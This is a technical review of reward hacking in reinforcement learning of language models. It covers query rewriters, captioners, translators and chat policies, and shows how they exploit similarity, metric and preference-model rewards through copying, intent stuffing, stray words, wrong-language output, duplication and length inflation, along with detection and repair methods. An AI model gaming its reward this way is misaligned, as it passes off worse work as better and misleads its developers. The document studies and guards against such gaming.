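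$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{base}}-p & \text{if } q'=q,\\ R_{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They describe a penalty of 0.05, but used 0.02 in the test that separates the two changes.

| Version, on HotpotQA | NDCG@10 | Share of queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 0.509 |
| Prompt that encourages alternatives | 0.694 | 0.951 |
| The same prompt and the penalty | 0.692 | 0.998 |

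The prompt eliminated nearly all the copies of original queries. The penalty removed most of the rest but slightly lowered NDCG, perhaps because some of the original queries were already the best option.

The penalty also has two weaknesses under GRPO. If every output in a group is a copy, they all lose the same amount and the penalty cancels out. The penalty also applies only to exact copies, so a policy can avoid it by adding a question mark. If fifteen outputs in a group are copies and the sixteenth differs only in punctuation and retrieves the same documents, the sixteenth output's reward is higher by $p$ and its advantage is +3.87. A high share of changed queries is therefore weak evidence that the policy has learned to rewrite them.

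Wang and colleagues also had the policy choose one of five strategies for each rewrite, such as adding related terms or splitting up a compound question. They then tried two ways of reshaping the NDCG reward. One, Strategic Credit Shaping, ranks the strategies in a group by average reward and divides each rewrite's reward by its strategy's rank. Suppose one strategy's rewrites score 0.9 and 0.5 and another's score 0.8 and 0.4. The second strategy has the lower average, so its rewards are halved to 0.4 and 0.2, and the rewrite that scored 0.8 now gets a lower reward than the one that scored 0.5. This teaches the policy which strategy to choose, but it misjudges some individual rewrites.

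Contrastive Reward Shaping subtracts a baseline, such as the group's median, from every reward. GRPO already subtracts the group's mean, so under its standard formula this step should change nothing.

| Rewriter | HotpotQA, NDCG@10 | NFCorpus, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original query) | 0.6633 | 0.3677 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.6366 | 0.3527 |
| Qwen3-4B, method of Jiang and colleagues | 0.6681 | 0.3676 |
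| Qwen3-4B, strategies and plain NDCG reward | 0.6894 | 0.3776 |
| Qwen3-4B, Strategic Credit Shaping | 0.6955 | 0.3967 |
| Qwen3-4B, Contrastive Reward Shaping | 0.6918 | 0.4035 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 0.7118 | 0.3711 |

Contrastive shaping beat the plain reward by 0.026 on NFCorpus. Either the training departed from standard GRPO, or results vary by that much from run to run. If they vary that much, the smaller gains from strategic shaping could also be noise. The gain from strategies and the new prompt is more convincing because all three versions beat the original query on both datasets. GPT-4.1 still did better on HotpotQA without any training, which supports Xu and colleagues' finding about strong models.

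The method of Jiang and colleagues scored almost the same as the original queries, as it would if it often copied them. Copying might also explain a result from Bansal and colleagues. The policy they trained on the top three results with the retrieval reward alone did no better than the original questions, and the two average ranking scores were identical to four decimal places. Bansal and colleagues multiply their reward by a factor for keeping the question's words and names, and an exact copy gets the full factor.

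### Naming several intents at once

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe a rewriter for video search at TikTok. It handles searches that people make just after watching a video, and uses both the query and the video to guess what they want. No correct rewrite exists to compare with, so the reward depends on what users clicked. The relevance model that helps rank videos in the live system scores each rewrite against three sets of videos: those that users tended to click, those they tended to ignore, and five random ones. If the average scores are $S_{\text{pos}}$, $S_{\text{neg}}$ and $S_{\text{rand}}$, the reward is roughly

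$$R=\frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{\,1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}.$$

The relevance score is a weighted sum of a text score (weight 0.33) and a multimodal score (weight 0.67). The paper doesn't specify whether either score compares embeddings, so the result is evidence about rewards from a search system's relevance model, which may not be based on embedding similarity.

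During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week and more of them hit the 30-token limit, while the reward measures kept rising. Wen and colleagues found that the policy was adding clauses that named several possible intents. A search for "jaguar", for example, might become a request for the animal, the car and the football team. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores for shared words, and the clicked videos covered more intents than the ignored ones, so the extra clauses raised $S_{\text{pos}}$ more than $S_{\text{neg}}$.

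The length limit hid part of the problem because the relevance model received only the first 30 tokens, as it would in the live system. The reward therefore could not distinguish a rewrite that ended there from one that broke off mid-clause.

Using the live system's own relevance model did not prevent this. A higher reward then means a higher relevance score in the live search, but results can still score high without being what the user wanted.

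The repair multiplies the reward by two penalties. For a rewrite of $L$ tokens,

$$R'=R\cdot\min\!\Big(\frac{25}{L},1\Big)^{0.05}\cdot c,$$

where $c$ is 0.98 if the rewrite hit the limit and 1 if it ended by itself. A rewrite that runs into the limit at 30 tokens keeps 97.1% of its reward. If the other two scores stay the same, adding intents still pays whenever it raises $S_{\text{pos}}$ by more than about 2.6%.

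Such a mild penalty can work because it can change which rewrites the policy learns from. Training takes the two best and the two worst of 30 sampled rewrites and teaches the policy to prefer the best. To test the penalty, Wen and colleagues trained two models on the same week of data and evaluated both on the following week.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
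| $S_{\text{pos}}$ | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| $S_{\text{pos}}/S_{\text{rand}}$ | 11.38 | 11.83 |
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share that hit the limit | 0.82 | 0.38 |

The rewrites became 17% shorter, and fewer than half as many hit the limit. The reward in the table includes the penalty, and roughly two-thirds of its rise comes just from having fewer rewrites at the limit. $S_{\text{pos}}$, which excludes the penalty, rose by 5%. This is surprising if the extra clauses had been inflating $S_{\text{pos}}$, because discouraging them should have lowered it. The policy without the penalty may have settled on a habit that raised reward early in training but was no longer the best one available. The difference could also be due to chance, since there was only one model per condition.

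### A gate for weekly updates

Wen and colleagues retrain the rewriter every week, starting from the deployed version. An automatic gate then compares the new and deployed models on the next week's searches. The new model replaces the old one only if all three reward measures in the table above improve and four stability measures stay within set limits: average length, the share of rewrites that hit the length limit, the entropy of the model's ten most probable next tokens, and how improbable its rewrites are under the model. Falling entropy means the model's word choices are becoming more predictable, which can be an early sign of collapse.

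Over five months, the gate accepted 16 of 20 models. It held back one because the main reward fell and three because of stability measures alone. Those three were probably not gaming the reward, because their reward measures had barely moved. Wen and colleagues describe them as drift that did not affect the reward, and the drift did not recur when they retrained on the next week's data. The pilot is the only clear case in which the stability measures revealed gaming.

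These measures can detect long or truncated rewrites, but they could miss a policy that names two intents in 20 tokens. The live system limits the damage by using the rewrite alongside the original query. When Wen and colleagues tried using only the rewrite in the final ranking stage, some engagement measures improved, but more unsafe videos appeared. And when the rewrite got the user's intent wrong, the original query was no longer there to correct the ranking.

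## Watching a run and repairing the reward

Gaming usually becomes visible during training when the reward keeps rising after other measures of quality have stopped improving, so a developer needs at least one of those measures in place before the run starts. The right repair depends on the fault. A developer can add a language check if the score ignores the output's language, or rescale the rewards if one of them dominates the sum. Such repairs have worked in published runs, but policies can exploit the added checks too.

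### Choosing a held-out measure

A held-out measure should use a different encoder from the reward and work on a different principle. Image captioning shows why. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trained a captioning model to maximize this similarity, which requires no reference captions. The model learned to add detail, but also to repeat words and end captions with stray ones. One caption for a picture of an airport ended "terminal window motion position area motionn".

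Two held-out measures didn't detect this. The first was how often searching with a caption returned its own picture as the top result. This rate rose from 21.8% before CLIP training to 42.5% after it, well above the 29.5% for captions written by people, but the search engine was also a CLIP model. The second was the share of words from people's descriptions of the background that appeared in the caption, which rose from 11.6% to 20.8%. It didn't use CLIP, but it was a recall score, so stray words didn't lower it.

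CIDEr, a word-overlap score for captions, fell from 110.3 to 11.2. Part of that fall could be harmless, because the reference captions are short and omit details that the policy had learned to mention, so someone had to read the policy's captions to tell whether they had become worse.

For a reward based on cosine similarity to a reference answer, good measures to watch are the share of numbers and names that match the reference, the scores of a language-model judge that is given the prompt but not the reference, and a small set of human ratings. The measure also needs enough prompts. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a drop of four points may be chance. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

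### Signals during the run

The main sign of gaming is that the reward rises while the held-out measure stays flat or falls. Li and colleagues, whose subtitle translator added content that was not in the source, saw this in their first run. The reward model's scores rose throughout, while GPT-4o's ratings improved at first and then fell. Translation length looked normal, so a developer tracking only reward and length would have missed the problem.

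Both scores should come from prompts outside the training set. If the reward rises on training prompts but falls on new ones, the policy is probably overfitting, as the translation models trained directly on BERTScore did.

| What changes | Likely fault | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs grow longer or repeat themselves | Extra text earns credit or costs nothing | Credit each token or point once, and count all the text in the length |
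| Outputs become very short | The reward ignores missing content | Check coverage, or add supervised training on complete texts |
| Outputs for different prompts become alike | A universal output | Return next-word training to the loss, or add a metric of another kind |
| Outputs change language or lose their grammar | The reward ignores language or grammar | Add a check for that property |
| Rewards within a group become almost equal | Noise decides the updates | Stop, or drop the division by the standard deviation |
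| One part of a summed reward rises and another falls | The part with the larger spread dominates | Normalize each part |
| Distance from the starting model jumps together with the reward | The policy has found a new kind of output | Read samples from before and after the jump |
| A learned reward rises and only the held-out measure falls | The reward model has never seen such outputs | Retrain it on current outputs |

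Counting exact duplicates misses outputs that share only an ending, so a better test of diversity is to score each output against the reference for a different prompt. If those scores approach the scores against the right references, the policy is close to a universal output. The spread of scores within a group can be compared with how much the score varies among harmless rewordings of one answer. If the spread is no larger than that variation, the group's ranking means little. A developer can measure the distance from the starting model even in a run with the KL penalty's weight set to zero, like that of Li and colleagues.

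Metrics can't replace reading the model's outputs. The outputs with the highest rewards matter most because training makes them more common, so it makes sense to read about twenty of them at every check. Outputs on which the reward and the held-out measure disagree most are also informative. The automatic gate for weekly updates to TikTok's query rewriter used several of these metrics, but someone would still have had to read the outputs to catch some faults.

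When gaming appears, returning to an earlier version of the policy is usually better than repairing the reward and continuing. Under GRPO, a penalty for a fault cancels out when every output in a group has that fault, so the repair works only while the policy still writes some outputs without it.

### Closing specific holes

The captioning researchers repaired their reward with a grammar score. They made bad captions by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human ones. They then trained CLIP's text encoder, with a small added network, to estimate the probability $g$ that a caption was an intact human one. The new reward was

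$$R=2\cdot 2.5\,\max(0,\cos)+g .$$

Training on CLIP alone had raised the average of $2.5\cos$ by about 0.10, which adds 0.20 to the reward in this formula. A caption that drops from $g=1$ to $g=0$ loses 1, so adding stray words now lowers the total reward. CIDEr recovered from 11.2 to 71.0, and the score on the search test fell from 42.5% to 35.8%, still above the score for human captions. Annotators preferred the repaired policy's captions in 51.0% of comparisons with a policy trained on CIDEr, and the other policy's captions in 30.8%. The margin was smaller against the model trained only on next-word prediction, at 49.0% to 41.8%. Nobody compared the repaired captions with the unrepaired ones, but the examples leave little doubt that the repaired ones are better.

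*Mending the Holes* applies the same approach to translation among about a hundred languages, many of which have few reference translations. Its method, WALAR, therefore starts from MetricX, a trained metric that can score a translation against the source alone, from −25 (worst) to 0. Training on MetricX exposed several holes:

- The policy answered in the wrong language. A Portuguese translation scored −1.85 when the prompt had asked for Spanish.
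- It paraphrased the source without translating it. An English paraphrase of an English sentence scored −0.66 when the target was Chinese.
- It added or omitted content. One Spanish translation about drug-resistant tuberculosis added a sentence on how doctors treat it and still scored −3.11.
- It wrote its translation twice. MetricX can also take a reference as input, and it apparently treated the second copy as one. A model with 0.5 billion parameters did this in every output, but the models with eight billion did not.

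WALAR adds two checks. A language detector gives any output in the wrong language the lowest possible reward. A word-alignment score $a$ then measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. It uses a multilingual encoder to embed every word in both texts, pairs words with similar embeddings, and computes an $F_1$ from the number of pairs. Omissions lower recall and additions lower precision. With $q$ as the MetricX score,

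$$R=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the language is wrong},\\ q+20\,a & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

Since $q$ is never below −25 and $a$ is never negative, an output in the wrong language can never get a higher reward than one in the right language. The Tibetan study's language rule did not guarantee this.

The table shows results for LLaMAX, an eight-billion-parameter translation model. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits words into pieces so that it works across languages. Outputs in the wrong language receive the lowest XCOMET score. The reference translations average 62 tokens.

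| Reward | spBLEU | XCOMET | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.73 | 65.73 | 7.67% | 83.02 |
| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 | 92.43% | 40.00 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 | 3.96% | 79.09 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 18.11 | 70.25 | 4.44% | 65.24 |

The language check alone solves the worst problem, but it leaves spBLEU lower than before training, while XCOMET is five points higher. The paper attributes the low spBLEU to added content. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model's outputs were even longer on average and had a higher spBLEU. Word alignment raises spBLEU by almost six points and brings the output length close to that of the references, but lowers XCOMET by 0.6 points.

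The best weight for word alignment also depends on the measure. On validation data, spBLEU rose from 12.88 with no weight to 18.32 with a weight of 5 and 19.71 with a weight of 20, while XCOMET was highest at 5. At 25, all the measures got worse. The researchers chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more, reasoning that training on one trained metric could inflate the scores of others. This is a sensible precaution, though a weight of 5 already gives about 80% of the gain in spBLEU.

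Human ratings support the final version. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, native speakers preferred its translations to the original model's in 42% of cases and rated the two equal in 34%, which leaves 24% for the original. For English–Kannada, they preferred the new translations in 51% of cases and the old ones in 10%. The ratings cover only two of more than 1,400 language directions, and no one rated versions with fewer checks.

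### When one reward dominates the sum

Adding a second reward does little if the first one varies much more. That is how the Llama model of Ichihara and colleagues came to answer in simple English when asked for readable Japanese. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward $R_i$ within the group before adding them:

$$A=\sum_i\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_i)}{\operatorname{std}(R_i)} .$$

The small group below shows the effect on individual outputs. The first and last rows give the scores of two outputs that the paper prints for the same sentence, and the middle row gives the untrained Llama model's average scores.

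| Output | BLEURT | Readability | Advantage from the plain sum | Sum of normalized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, harder to read | 0.69 | 0.40 | −1.22 | −0.12 |
| Japanese, average | 0.65 | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.23 | −0.08 |

In this group, the standard deviation is 0.05 for BLEURT and 0.24 for readability. With the plain sum, the English answer wins easily. After normalization, the average Japanese translation wins because it does reasonably well on both scores, but the English answer still scores slightly higher than the more accurate translation. Normalization makes the two rewards count equally, but it doesn't rule out answers in the wrong language.

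A direct language check does penalize outputs in the wrong language. When the researchers trained the same Llama model to write readable Chinese, ordinary GRPO raised the share of non-Chinese outputs from 14.7% to 68.7%. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation did not help (70.7%), because the larger reward still had the most influence on training. MO-GRPO lowered the share to 5.6%, and ordinary GRPO with a large penalty for other languages lowered it to 1.2%.

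Both repairs made the translations better overall. GPT-4o mini preferred the policy trained with ordinary GRPO to the untrained model 33.2% of the time. The figure was 71.7% with normalization, 71.5% with the language penalty and 74.0% with both. If a developer already knows the flaw in the reward, fixing it directly works about as well as normalization, but normalization doesn't require knowing the flaw beforehand.

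MO-GRPO also gives a noisy or unimportant reward as much influence as a reliable one, unless the developer sets weights. Conflicting rewards may also cancel each other out. In a test on general instructions, one reward was a preference model that favors long answers, and the other favored answers close to the reference length. With MO-GRPO, a Qwen model's preference score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues count this as success because neither reward was sacrificed, but the policy had hardly learned anything.

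### Crediting each step once

Repetition calls for a change in how the reward counts matches. One-to-one matching does this for tokens, and SCPO, the method of *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, does it for the steps of an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. If a step of a failed attempt matches a new step of a successful one with a similarity $s$ of at least 0.6, it earns

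$$\frac{s-0.4}{0.6},$$

times a fixed weight. A similarity of 0.85 earns 0.75 before weighting. If the agent repeats that step ten times, it still earns 0.75 in total, where a reward without the rule could pay 7.5.

The researchers tested the rule on simulated household tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The agent completed 93.7% of tasks with the rule and 90.1% without it, averaged over three runs. The first figure has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so the overall difference could be chance. The gap was wider on tasks that required placing two objects, where the agent completed 90.9% with the rule and 77.8% without it. On two kinds of task where success was already common, the agent did better without the rule, completing 100%.

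Removing the rule caused no collapse, perhaps because the similarity reward is a small addition here. It applies only to failed attempts, and the agent still receives its main reward for completing the task. A policy trained on similarity alone would have much more to gain from repetition.

The rule controls how often a match counts, but it doesn't check whether the match is correct. SCPO showed no clear improvement in early tests on mathematics and programming. The paper attributes this to the general-purpose scoring model, which can't reliably distinguish a correct step from a subtly wrong one.

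### Retraining the reward model

Checks and counting rules help when the developer can describe the fault. Alternatively, the developer can train the reward model on the policy's current outputs. Li and colleagues had trained their reward model to prefer GPT-4o's subtitle translations to those of the original Qwen model. It chose correctly 99.5% of the time, but its training data included only the original model's mistakes, and training the policy would soon change what it wrote.

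The method, RIVAL, alternates between training the policy and training the reward model. After a round of GRPO, the current policy translates the texts again. The reward model then learns to rank GPT-4o's translations above these new ones, along with some from earlier rounds so that it doesn't forget old faults. The next round of GRPO uses the updated reward model.

| Subtitle translator | GPT-4o rating (1 to 4) | COMETKiwi |
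|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| GRPO, original reward model | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| GRPO, reward model retrained once | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| GRPO, reward model retrained twice | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The first retraining moved the policy from below the supervised fine-tuning baseline to above it. After the second, GPT-4o's rating fell while the COMETKiwi score rose slightly. GPT-4o also wrote the translations that the reward model learned to prefer, so its ratings may favor policies that imitate its style. That bias could have inflated the first gain somewhat, but it is less likely to explain the later drop.

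Li and colleagues suggest that preferences between translations leave the policy too much freedom, and that a more concrete target would make it more stable. They tested this on a standard English–Chinese benchmark by also training the reward model to predict BLEU. BLEU fell in each round with preferences alone, from 33.34 to 30.14, but rose from 34.76 to 39.39 when BLEU prediction was added. COMETKiwi also rose with the addition. They did not try this on subtitles, where the second round had gone wrong, because the only reference translations there were GPT-4o's.

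RIVAL takes a lot of compute and data. Its reward model has 72 billion parameters, ten times as many as the policy, and needs new training data every round. A developer could retrain an embedding encoder similarly, teaching it to place the policy's latest bad outputs farther from the references. But similar training made Ralev and colleagues' encoders worse at search, so the developer would need to test each retrained encoder again.

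### Each added check is another target

In WALAR, one repair to the reward made another necessary. Word alignment gives high scores to words copied from the source, since a word matches itself. In early experiments this led to translations that mixed two languages, and the language detector often missed the mixture. WALAR added a second detector to find the foreign words and removed them before computing the alignment score.

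The published alignment formula may have another flaw. It divides the number of matched pairs by the number of words, but one source word can belong to several pairs. Suppose a three-word source has a correct three-word translation, giving three pairs and an $F_1$ of 1. If the policy repeats one of the translated words three more times, there are six pairs. Precision is then 6/6, recall is 6/3, and $F_1$ rises to 1.33, which adds almost seven points to the reward. The trained policy's outputs stayed close to the references in length, so it evidently did not exploit this on a large scale. MetricX may penalize such repetition enough to prevent it, but counting each source word at most once would be safer.

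The grammar score for captions has a similar limit. It was trained on five kinds of random damage, so it may miss errors that don't resemble them. It also doesn't measure whether a caption is true. One repaired caption describes airplanes "parked on a wet airport terminal", which is grammatical but puts them on the building.

Adding a check to the reward also means it can no longer serve as an independent test of the policy. The share of LLaMAX's translations into Swahili that were in the right language rose from 83% to nearly 100%, but the detector that measured this was also part of the reward. Similarly, the tool that set the Chinese penalty was also used to measure the 1.2% of outputs in the wrong language. These figures are probably about right, since detecting a whole text's language is fairly easy. The same overlap would be a serious problem for a grammar score or a language-model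 judge. A developer who moves a held-out measure into the reward therefore needs a new one before the next run.

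## Comparison with learned preference models

Developers can do without reference answers by training on a preference model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs. Policies game preference models too, often by writing longer answers. Two studies from 2025 compared a preference model with BERTScore as the training reward. In one, training on the preference model raised a language-model judge's ratings much more than training on BERTScore did, but people disliked the long answers that resulted. In the other, the two rewards did equally well. Differences in the reference answers probably explain part of the difference in results.

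### Fitting a preference model

A labeler reads a prompt $x$ and two outputs and picks one. The preference model gives each output a score $r(x,y)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking by pairwise comparison, the probability that the labeler prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

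Fitting adjusts the model's weights to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

If the two outputs have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.693. If the chosen output's score is 2 higher, its chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.127. If its score is 2 lower, the loss is 2.127. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude $1-P$, where $P$ is the chance the model gives the chosen output, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence.

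Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the preference model's loss, and it doesn't affect GRPO either, because GRPO subtracts the group average. The difference between two scores, however, determines the predicted chance that one response is preferred over the other. A lead of 0.01 corresponds to a 50.25% chance, which is practically a tie. GRPO discards this information, so near-ties between preference scores can turn into large advantages, as they do with cosines.

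The loss also can't separate quality from features that correlate with it. In the chatbot comparisons that Chang and colleagues analyzed, always picking the longer answer matched people's choices 65.1% of the time. A preference model whose only input was which answer was longer would minimize its loss by scoring the longer one higher by $\log(0.651/0.349)=0.62$, which would reduce the loss from 0.693 to 0.647. People may have preferred the longer answers because they contained more information, but a policy trained on the resulting score can earn reward for length without adding information.

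*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) lists several ways to exploit learned preference models, including length, agreeing with the user, excessive politeness and heavy formatting. Comparing the output with a reference answer limits some of these. Under BERTScore, for example, irrelevant sentences usually lower precision.

### How far a reward can go and how much it adds

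A comparison of rewards has to measure separately how far training can push a reward before quality falls and how much quality improves before that point. A reward can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In translation, training with BERTScore as the reward stayed stable where training with BLEURT collapsed, but it hardly improved the translations.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured both for preference models. Human labels would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so a fixed "gold" reward model took the place of the labelers. The researchers fitted preference models to its choices, optimized policies against those models and tracked the gold score. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

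$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)} .$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the preference model, including its size. The curve peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. It returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Two invented rewards show why the questions need separate answers.

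| Reward | Gain at a KL of 7.4 | Gain at a KL of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| A ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$) | 1.36 (peak) | 0 |
| B ($\alpha=0.3$, $\beta=0.1$) | 0.54 | 0.74 (peak) |

B tolerates about seven times as much KL, but a developer who stops in time gets nearly twice as much improvement from A. A comparison at a single stopping point could favor either one, so it is safer to save several versions of the policy from each run, score them on a held-out measure and plot the results against KL.

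Those plots are comparable only within one optimization method. For the same amount of optimization, reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence from the initial model than sampling many outputs and keeping the best. In the 2022 experiments, a stronger KL penalty changed how quickly the gold score rose but didn't improve the best gold score at a given KL divergence.

The decline also occurs without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's choices to measure quality, and found that the same curve fitted well. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and quality but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. The effect of adding preference data is hard to predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward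 optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the number of preference pairs but found no explicit rule for how it affects the results.

The classic comparison of a learned preference model with a similarity score is the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues. People preferred summaries optimized for the preference model to summaries optimized for ROUGE, though heavy optimization made both kinds of summaries worse. But ROUGE only counts shared words, and embedding similarity might do better.

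### Four rewards on the same prompts

Li and colleagues, who introduced PrefBERT, tested this on open-ended questions and instructions. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, with a separate run for each of four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, PrefBERT and the preference model GRM-LLaMA-3B. Each run made one pass through about 29,500 prompts, with four sampled answers per prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens.

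The prompts came from three datasets. ELI5 has Reddit questions and users' simple explanations. Alpaca has instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model. LongForm pairs existing documents with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them. GPT-4 rated answers to about 3,300 test prompts from 1 to 5, and people rated answers to 150 of them on the same scale. The table gives the results for the larger model.

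| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average length in words | Answers with Markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 29% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 22% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 24% |
| Preference model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 67% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 | 16% |

The policy trained on the preference model clearly gamed its reward. By step 60 it was filling all 1,024 available tokens, and its reward leveled off because it could not write more. GPT-4 rated this policy highest of the six, even though its instructions called for concise answers. A developer who used only GPT-4 as a held-out measure would have chosen the policy that people rated second lowest.

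The policy trained with BERTScore didn't have this problem. It wrote about as much as the references, which average 185 words, and on average it repeated itself no more than the untrained model did, although greedy matching can encourage repetition. But its answers didn't improve. GPT-4's rating fell by 0.10, and the human rating rose by 0.02, a change too small to mean much on 150 prompts. The annotators found many of the answers generic. When asked to categorize three AI technologies, the policy defined each one but didn't sort them into categories.

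BERTScore rose by about 0.25 during training, which is a lot for a score whose values usually fall within a narrow range. Li and colleagues treat the rise as small and take it as a sign that the reward gave a weak signal. But the policy may have learned something that BERTScore measures and the raters didn't value, such as the style of the references.

The smaller model's results support this reading. With BERTScore as the reward, its GPT-4 rating fell from 3.21 to 2.47. On the Reddit questions, the share of answers rated 4 or higher fell from 49.2% to 0.9%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references gave 2.57 overall and also did very badly on the Reddit questions. Both methods pull the policy toward casual answers by anonymous users, which are often worse than what the model could already write. The paper doesn't report lengths or repetition rates for the smaller policies, so degenerate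 outputs could also explain part of the drop.

The human ratings need some caution because all four annotators co-wrote the paper. They didn't see the models' names, but a 710-word answer is easy to recognize. Some of the overall averages also don't match the ratings for each dataset. PrefBERT's policy has an overall rating of 3.36, but its ratings on the three datasets are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5. Each dataset has 50 prompts, so the overall averages should be 3.55 for PrefBERT, 3.27 for the untrained model, 3.20 for ROUGE-L, 3.18 for BERTScore and 2.52 for the preference model. With these averages, PrefBERT still ranks first among the four rewards and the preference model last, but BERTScore and ROUGE-L drop below the untrained model.

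The annotators also ranked the answers to each prompt. The preference model's policy had a slightly higher reported win rate than the untrained model, 14.8% against 12.6%, which is hard to reconcile with its rating being 0.66 points lower. People evidently disliked the long answers in some respects, but it is uncertain how much.

### Did PrefBERT's policy find a style?

PrefBERT compares each answer with the same references that BERTScore uses, and the policy trained with it improved on both sets of ratings. PrefBERT was trained on quality ratings, so its scores can reflect clarity or completeness, while a matching formula measures only closeness to the reference. It has 150 million parameters, a twentieth as many as the preference model.

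Some of the gain may come from presentation. The share of answers with Markdown formatting rose from 29% to 81%, a larger rise than with the preference model. Three of the answers printed in the paper open with "Certainly!" and a phrase that restates the request in a promotional tone. In one of them, PrefBERT's policy describes Jagadeesh Kanna as a technology entrepreneur who founded a furniture company, while the reference and the untrained model both describe him as a film actor. The paper presents this answer as an example of better instruction following.

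A few examples can't show that the policy gamed PrefBERT, and people may well prefer formatted answers. But an answer that contradicts the reference on the main fact should worry anyone who uses a reference-based metric for factual questions. Before training, a developer could check for this problem by scoring well-formatted wrong answers and plain correct ones against the same references.

### When the references are better than the policy

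Chang and colleagues got a more favorable result for similarity to references. They mainly used BLEU as the reward and compared it with an eight-billion-parameter preference model. They started from pretrained models, before the developers' instruction tuning. The table gives the average score on four chatbot benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Supervised fine-tuning ran for as many steps as GRPO.

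| Starting model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference model | BLEU | Official instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 | 40.1 |

BLEU came close to the preference model on two of the three models trained. But supervised fine-tuning did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama, so a developer who already has the references might not need reinforcement learning. The training steps aren't equivalent, since fine-tuning took nine passes through the data to match GRPO's step count.

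A smaller experiment included BERTScore, which compares embeddings. With five references and the 1,000 hardest prompts, it brought the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to 44.2. On the same prompts, the preference model reached 44.1, BLEU with the same five references 44.2, and BLEU with one reference from the original dataset 45.3. These differences are too small to rank the rewards. The choice of prompts mattered more. With BLEU as the reward, 1,000 random prompts gave 40.7, and the easiest ones gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. Chang and colleagues chose the hard prompts by their low BLEU scores. This does not seem to have disadvantaged the preference model, which did no better on the prompts that it had scored lowest itself.

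The source of the references also made a large difference. Training on single references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a score of 42.4, while references from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 34.6, hardly better than no training. Yet when Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on finished chatbot answers, its scores using Gemini's references matched human choices 69.5% of the time, only a few points less than with Claude's. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, and the policy could write at most 512 tokens in training, so it may never have come close enough to them to get a useful signal.

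BERTScore probably helped here and failed in the study by Li and colleagues because the models had different starting points. A pretrained model can learn much from a decent reference answer, but a model that has already gone through instruction tuning may write better answers than the references, and then greater similarity makes it worse. Fine-tuning on the references raised the scores of all three pretrained models here, but lowered GPT-4's rating of Li and colleagues' instruction-tuned 3B model by a full point. The studies also differ in model size, prompts and number of references, so this explanation is plausible but untested. A simple precaution would be to have people compare the references with the untrained policy's answers, and to avoid a similarity-based reward if they prefer the policy's answers.

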